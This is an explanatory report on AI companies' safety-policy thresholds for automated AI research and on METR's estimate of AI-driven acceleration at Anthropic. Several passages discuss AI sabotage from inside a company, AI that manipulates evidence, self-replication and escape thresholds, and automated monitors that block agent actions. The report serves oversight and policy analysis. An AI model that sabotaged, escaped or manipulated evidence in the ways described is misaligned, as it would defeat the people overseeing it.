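Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are working towards automated AI research, and all three list it as a danger in their safety policies. Each policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company is supposed to take steps such as strengthening its security or stopping training. The companies wrote the policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research most often, and it publishes the old versions with its reasons for each change.

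### Anthropic's thresholds before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

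Anthropic's 2023 policy did not yet have a separate threshold for AI research. The closest was autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adjust to new conditions without human help. A model that reached this level would have needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the 2023 policy specified placeholder tests of autonomy, with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

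In October 2024, before any model had officially reached its threshold for AI that can spread by itself, Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards.

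The same revision added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it made effective scaling dramatically faster. The entry-level researcher was about as senior as OpenAI's later research intern, but the intern works under human direction, while Anthropic's model would have to do the whole job. Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which Anthropic estimated had increased about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic added the threshold because AI that sped up AI research could bring unpredictable advances faster than the company could evaluate them. It also thought automated AI research might be an early sign of automated research in other fields.

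Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead had to make an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of this period, the company could deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds or if the stricter safeguards were already in place. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it therefore had to treat the model as though it had.

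In March 2025 Anthropic split the two abilities into separate AI research and development (R&D) thresholds, AI R&D-4 (the entry-level researcher) and AI R&D-5 (dramatic acceleration). At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explained how it had reduced them. AI R&D-5 also required stronger security. The split made the wording clearer without changing either ability. In the same update, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It said that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment added needless complexity.

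### Did Anthropic lose the ability to rule out the entry-level threshold?

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published a rewritten policy without that threshold.

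Anthropic continued to say that it could rule out that the threshold had been crossed, though with less confidence than before. Under the burden of proof it had accepted in 2024, admitting that it couldn't rule this out would have had the same consequences as crossing the threshold.

Crossing the threshold would have added little to what Anthropic was already doing, although the timing of its removal looks suspicious because Anthropic's models were getting close to it. The main new duty would have been the written case about misaligned models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as the February statement. Anthropic had also explained in 2025 that the danger at the entry-level threshold was mostly an AI sabotaging the company from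 inside, rather than somebody stealing the model.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has a separate threshold for sabotage. It covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and deceiving people, if such systems could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. An AI could meet that description without being able to do a junior researcher's job. The policy therefore still addresses the concern behind the entry-level threshold, with a threshold that is arguably easier to meet.

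The change removed a milestone that outsiders could understand. Under the earlier policy, the public would have learned when AI could do the whole job of a new researcher at Anthropic. Nothing in the later versions would produce a similar announcement. Anthropic seems to have noticed the gap, since it wrote in the new policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding responses. In July 2026 that sentence was still in the policy, and Anthropic had not added any such thresholds.

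### Two years of progress in one

The remaining threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there, the field is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could soon lead to the other dangers. The working test in version 3.0 was whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which closely resembles the old definition of dramatic acceleration.

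Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Kwa's estimates showed that the two are very different, because researchers also need chips. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined the threshold by the pace of progress and gave two ways to meet it.

The first, which could be called the staff route, requires models that can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on these employees, an AI replacement would qualify if it cost up to about $5 billion a year. Meeting this requirement is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher, and harder than building the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which replaces only the people who write code.

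The pace route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes largely from automated research, rather than from hiring or more chips, so that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

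If computing keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithmic progress would have to run three times as fast to double the overall pace in this example. Anthropic's staff guessed that they were getting about four times as much done, but that alone didn't show that the company had met the threshold, because researchers' output can rise more than algorithmic progress speeds up.

Anthropic wrote on its updates page that this revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but wrote in the policy's change log that the new definition "involves some substantive changes" to reflect its intent better. The second description is more accurate. The revision lowered the bar by adding the staff route as another way to reach the threshold, and raised it by ruling out the productivity reading. It also replaced a fixed historical baseline with an estimate of what would have happened without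 AI, which nobody can observe. The baseline could matter more than any of the wording. Two years at the 35-fold annual rate that Anthropic estimated in 2024 would mean growth of more than 1,200-fold, about 15 times as much as in the new example, which uses a ninefold rate. That rate was only an illustration, but Anthropic did not state the real baseline.

In July, Anthropic made the pace route stricter. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration if it continues, whereas the April text required only that it could.

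Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and still does, but chips have become scarce, so without AI it would grow only threefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because ninefold growth would otherwise take two years. That would satisfy the numerical test in the April wording, but the July wording would require 81-fold growth a year.

Anthropic wrote that it would not consider the threshold crossed in a case like this. If other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, progress would probably continue at the same rate. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change suits that purpose because it brings the policy closer to the tipping point, where gains feed further gains. A company can double its pace once without reaching that point. But Anthropic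 must now judge whether acceleration is likely to continue, which Cunningham and colleagues could not settle with public data. Anthropic has much better data, but outsiders have to take more of its judgment on trust.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed models dated a week after the July wording took effect and found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic declared the pace route met, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explained that the policy allows for expectations because tests show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waited for the tests would act too late.

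| Date and version | Threshold for automated AI research | What had to follow | Did the bar move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 1.0 | None of its own; the nearest was AI that could replicate and adapt without help | ASL-3 safeguards, with a pause if they were not ready | Starting point |
| October 2024, 2.0 | Automate an entry-level remote researcher's whole job, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | New threshold for research; the bar for replication rose |
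| March 2025, 2.1 | The same two abilities as separate thresholds | For the entry-level researcher, a written case on misalignment risks; for acceleration, stronger security too | Clarified |
| February 2026, 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Five company plans; a delay only in certain competitive situations | Rose, because the entry-level threshold disappeared |
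| April 2026, 3.1 | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI | The same; Anthropic stated that it was free to pause anyway | Mostly clarified, with changes in both directions |
| July 2026, 3.4 | The same staff route; the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace of the past, with more acceleration likely | The same | Rose for the pace route |

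### The end of the pause pledge

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the policy required prompt measures to reduce the risk in the meantime. But if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough, it was still supposed to stop, whatever its competitors did.

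Anthropic ended this commitment in version 3.0. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, and that if a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated the plans it would carry out regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

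Under the recommendations, a company whose models cross the automated research threshold should be able to argue strongly that nobody, not even a team backed by a powerful state, an employee with full access or the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. It should treat its own evidence with suspicion, because AI may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it.

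Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It will:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems;
- systematically test whether Claude behaves as intended, including by examining what happens inside the model;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them;
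- publish risk reports and have at least one independent expert review them.

None of these requires Anthropic to stop anything, and it had begun some of them long before it declared the threshold met. It had started the security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the fourth item in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it tested against its bug bounties for safeguards on biological weapons. Preparing early is sensible, but it means that crossing the threshold sets off less new activity than the policy's table might suggest.

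Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, which both depend on its competitors. The duty applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

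Companies seem most likely to face a case between these situations. If two rivals are close behind and one is careless, or Anthropic can't tell how careful they are, the policy doesn't require a delay, because Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor competitors it knows to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgment. If it decides to continue partly because other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning, and the risk report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

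*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by a supporter of the rewrite who was not speaking for Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so the essay concludes that people who thought the company had bound itself were mistaken. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be true, but a pledge to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it before having to act on it.

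Anthropic's reasoning is strongest when it has paused and reckless rivals are overtaking it. But when it gave up the pledge, it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" and only looked likely. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception if the situation arose. There is some case for settling the rule in advance, because a company about to lose its lead has a stronger motive to see every rival as reckless. But Anthropic's new rule still leaves it to judge what its rivals are doing.

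The argument continued into the fall. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, included the end of the unilateral commitments in a list of the company's failings. Amodei replied with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes holds back without a pledge, but Calvin's complaint was about what it would have to do when holding back required greater sacrifices.

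Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has stated that the company may pause whenever it thinks best, and would "strongly consider" doing so for safety, even when nothing in the policy requires it. Amodei used that freedom on November 30, when he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days more generally. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Unlike any of the five plans, a waiting period acts directly on the feedback loop, because it lengthens the time an improvement in AI takes to speed up research.

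### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in several categories of risk. One category, model autonomy, combined AI research with the ability to survive and spread. A model would be rated high if it could take a significant step towards self-improvement by doing open-ended, original machine-learning work in a production codebase. It would be rated critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's control, sustain itself in the outside world with little instruction, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and confirming a way to halve the computing a task needs.

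OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was still rated high after safeguards, and would not continue developing one whose risk was still rated critical.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and replaced the model autonomy category with AI self-improvement. The ability to replicate became a subject for further research, with no threshold that required safeguards. OpenAI said it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. A model now reaches the high threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024.

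The early sign of OpenAI's critical threshold is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The late sign is an improvement as large as a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, a step like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. This is a much higher bar than an AI finding one doubling in efficiency by itself. The high threshold is harder to compare because it used to describe what a model could do and now describes how much the model helps people.

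OpenAI requires stronger security at the high level and, at the critical level, a halt to further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. On paper, OpenAI thus kept the kind of stop that Anthropic later gave up. But the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and remains more careful than that developer.

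Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had two for machine-learning research. The first covered AI that could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The second covered AI that could automate all of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor. If a model approached these levels before safeguards were ready, the company would pause the model's release or further development, or take other precautions.

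The February 2025 version redefined the lower level as AI that speeds up progress substantially beyond its historical rate, without specifying a number. It redefined the higher level as AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a cost comparable to the team's. The cost condition is easier to meet than before because a comparable cost is now enough. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews for these levels to cover large-scale use inside the company, where AI that automates research would do most of its work.

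| Company and date | Threshold for automated AI research | What had to follow | Did the bar move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High: original research work that is a significant step towards self-improvement. Critical: fully autonomous AI research, self-replication or escape | No release if still high after safeguards; no further development if still critical | Starting point |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are defined | Critical rose; high changed in kind |
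| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Significant acceleration, such as tripled algorithmic progress; full automation at a fraction of human cost | Stronger safeguards, with a possible hold on release or development | Starting point |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Substantial acceleration over historical rates; automation of any AI team's work at comparable cost | Security recommended for each level | Lower level less specific; higher level easier on cost |

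Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers are further apart than they look. If doubling the overall pace, as Anthropic's policy requires, takes algorithmic progress three times as fast, then the fivefold pace in OpenAI's late sign takes algorithmic progress nine times as fast. Google DeepMind's 2024 figure, tripled algorithmic progress, would be close to Anthropic's. The same speedup could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold, fall far short of OpenAI's critical one, and leave Google DeepMind to decide whether it was "substantial".

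Google DeepMind also presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other companies do. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, all three companies had policies that could excuse them from their strictest safeguards if a competitor was careless.

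## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, so checking it requires estimating the pace and how much of it is due to AI. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shortly before Anthropic declared the threshold met. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

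### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in Anthropic's training methods, the computing power used for each kind of training, staff numbers, employee surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed list of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

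Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data, and much of the data it did provide came through two Anthropic researchers, who also did some of the analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speedup, but they work for the company METR was assessing.

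Before they started, the assessors had reason to expect a small speedup, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing. A large speedup would need some other input to grow remarkably fast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped explain AI 2027's milestones, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remained.

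### Reading a speed off a test score

The main public evidence is a chart of model scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope of a line fitted to those scores over time gives the rate of progress in points per year. METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), who redrew the chart, put the recent trend at 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, which implies about 15 points a year before. At the old speed, 29 points would have taken nearly two years, which is why METR said Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. Each point stands for a multiplication, so the change is larger than "doubling" suggests. On the Epoch index, a gain of 6.5 points has gone with a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. If Anthropic's version works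 the same way, 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase and 29 points to nearly ninetyfold.

The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the points around the lines, not the choices made before drawing them, and those choices matter more. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, according to Lorica, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

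The estimate depends partly on whether it includes models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the document that accompanied one of Anthropic's small Haiku models. Without them, thezvi concedes, one could still argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and then continued at the old pace.

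Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's Opus models, which had been its largest. A bigger model can raise scores once without making the next improvement come any sooner, so a jump is much less worrying than a steeper line. dprkay agreed that the data rule out a jump alone, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fit quite well. The chart has too few models to easily distinguish between these two explanations.

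Another choice is whether to compare Anthropic with its own past or with the whole field. After METR's report came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's scores had begun rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, but the rate for the best score in the field has not doubled twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were poor at the time, so nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's shouldn't simply be the result of the same advance in training, a year late.

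This objection is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's line stayed steep after 2024, so Anthropic's could stay steep for the same reason, even after the company has caught up and without any help from AI. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But it believes that by October 2026 AI was causing most of the extra speed.

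| Way of measuring | Speed compared with an earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate that thezvi cites, without the newest models | about 1.7 times |
| dprkay's line after a one-time jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest results across methods | 1.1 and 2.9 times |
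| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

### Chips, spending and AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, which can improve models without better research, did not cause the acceleration. It based this on Anthropic's internal figures for the compute used in each area of training.

The growth rate of computing matters here, not the total amount. Suppose Anthropic tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025. The extra chips would then add about as many points a year as before, which would account for part of the old 15 points but not for the additional 14. Those would have to come from better methods, better data or some other kind of spending.

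Other kinds of spending could still explain the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. A company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without training its final models on chips any faster than before.

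A company can also spend more on running AI, known as inference compute. This complicates the question in two ways. First, a model may score higher when it uses more computing on each test question, so part of an index's rise could come from the extra computing. METR looked at how much agents had spent on sample tasks, presumably for this reason. Second, companies run many more AI agents as research workers. That does count as AI speeding up research, but some of the speedup comes from running more agents rather than better ones.

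The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for coding can't keep growing 100-fold every six months, because it can't exceed 100%. Any gains from this shift will therefore slow unless the agents improve or OpenAI buys many more chips.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For a doubling of the overall pace, this implies an AI speedup of 1.8 if AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 if the causes multiply together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's assessment as implying an AI speedup of about 1.7.

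The result depends heavily on the starting total. With the multiplying method, a total of 3 gives 2.4, while the total of 1.4 that includes other companies' models gives 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected before the assessment. Whether METR's finding should have surprised anyone therefore depends mostly on how much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

### Are researchers working ten times as fast?

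If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

To double overall progress, algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the researchers' output, so their output must rise to 4 to 9 times its old level. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring has continued at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more help each month just to hold the new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift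 is perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a "time warp bubble" in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. This is a more demanding standard than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people have to coordinate and so don't get ten times as much done as one.

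In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Cotra finds the new figure surprisingly close to her own estimate. Under her square-root assumption, a 12-fold uplift would make algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

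There are good reasons to doubt the agreement. In the 2025 trial, developers who took 19% longer with AI believed they had been faster. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions may have affected the answers. The November assessment describes its own interviews and polls as "consistent with" a doubling and hard to interpret, and they don't support a much stronger conclusion.

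People may also mean different things by "12 times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the earlier claim of fourfold gains to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who each did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The essay called such a gain very unlikely. An employee answering a Slack poll could easily mean that one task now takes a twelfth of the time, or that they built twelve small tools in a week when they once would have built one. Either could be true of someone whose research had sped up only twofold.

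Kwa's estimate from code output is also lower. His central guess for the uplift in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.5 times, which under Cotra's assumptions makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. AI may have helped much more by October 2026, since Anthropic had newer models by then. But if AI helped only that much in the spring, it can't explain much of a doubling that began in October 2025. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered at first and that AI's share grew later.

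### What the public version leaves out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. According to Cotra, this evidence included the assessors' reasons for believing that AI caused most of the speedup.

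Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the cuts make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is consistent with Anthropic's wish to slow the field down. Naam thinks a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress is irresponsible to withhold the evidence, and thezvi suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.

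The assessors' overall judgment is still informative because they saw evidence that hasn't been made public. They settled on about 2, close to the 1.9 on the public chart, so the unpublished evidence apparently didn't point to a very different speed. That evidence may also be less decisive than outsiders imagine. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

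METR found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Without such a limit, it sees a significant risk that better AI will speed up research even more. But its assessment of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the current one. Outsiders can't check this assessment either, because Anthropic cut the analysis of the various bottlenecks. The dispute over experiment compute therefore remains largely unresolved.

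The assessors also list reasons why they may have set the speed too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more automation may be coming, and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work. The speed could also be too high, because of Anthropic's slow start and possibly because they gave too little weight to causes other than AI. The index consists mainly of tasks whose answers can be checked, where one would expect AI to improve fastest, so their main conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

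### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic had published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task under supervision.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

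Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. A steady bias would distort the 26% more than the rise from February, because it would affect both months. Written records also capture some kinds of work better than others. If a researcher spends a week deciding that a project is a dead end, the decision may appear on Slack as one sentence.

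The index is of little use for estimating the speedup. If AI had removed all the human time from 26% of the work and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35. The actual speedup could be lower because people still supervise that 26%, or higher because AI helps with most of the remaining work. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger.

AI does nearly all of the routine checking of AI agents' work at Anthropic, although the employees who assign the work also look at the results. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system reviewed their work afterwards and flagged around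 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing used for AI research, a figure that Anthropic considers conservative.

### A test with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

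This is the clearest case of AI surpassing people at part of the research process. It is also close to the best possible case for AI, because the goal never changes and a computer can measure every attempt in seconds or minutes. The starting code evidently had a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have presumably already worked hard on the code behind Anthropic's real training runs, so it should have much less. A 52-fold saving there would equal more than three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year, and nothing in METR's findings resembles that.

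Anthropic also tried to test judgment. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

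Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. A model might do quite well just by suggesting something different each time. The rise between models is more meaningful, though with 129 cases the sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. Anthropic reports a larger rise on real coding sessions, where Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided what counted as success here too.

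All of these figures are self-reported and unaudited, as Tom's Hardware noted, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to make its product look powerful, though it's less clear how it would gain from saying the product may soon be hard to control.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The success rates OpenAI cited for its research intern come from work its researchers gave to agents. An agent that needs human help once in a day's work, as more than half did on the longest successful tasks, may still save a researcher most of that day. But somebody has to be there to notice the problem, so the company can't run a thousand such agents without a thousand people's attention.

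Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Argon model, and OpenAI updated its own in November. Naam used both to work out the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

Forecasters who work from benchmarks estimate that AI can complete far longer tasks than Naam found. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam calculates that estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. Some of the gap was predictable, because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows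 the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

The trend matters more here than the gap. In September, before METR's assessment, Naam read OpenAI's figures as showing a flat trend on real research tasks. With the November data, he found that the length of task AI could handle had grown between June and October, but much more slowly than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 predicted. If AI were speeding up its own development and the gains carried over to ordinary research, one would expect faster growth than predicted.

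The success rate on two-hour tasks may stay flat partly because researchers give agents harder problems and vaguer requests as the agents get better, which makes the two-hour tasks more difficult. Naam's adjustment accounts for ambiguity at only one point in time. The AI system that judges success might also become stricter or more lenient as OpenAI changes it. A company could test this by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, much as Anthropic does with its training code.

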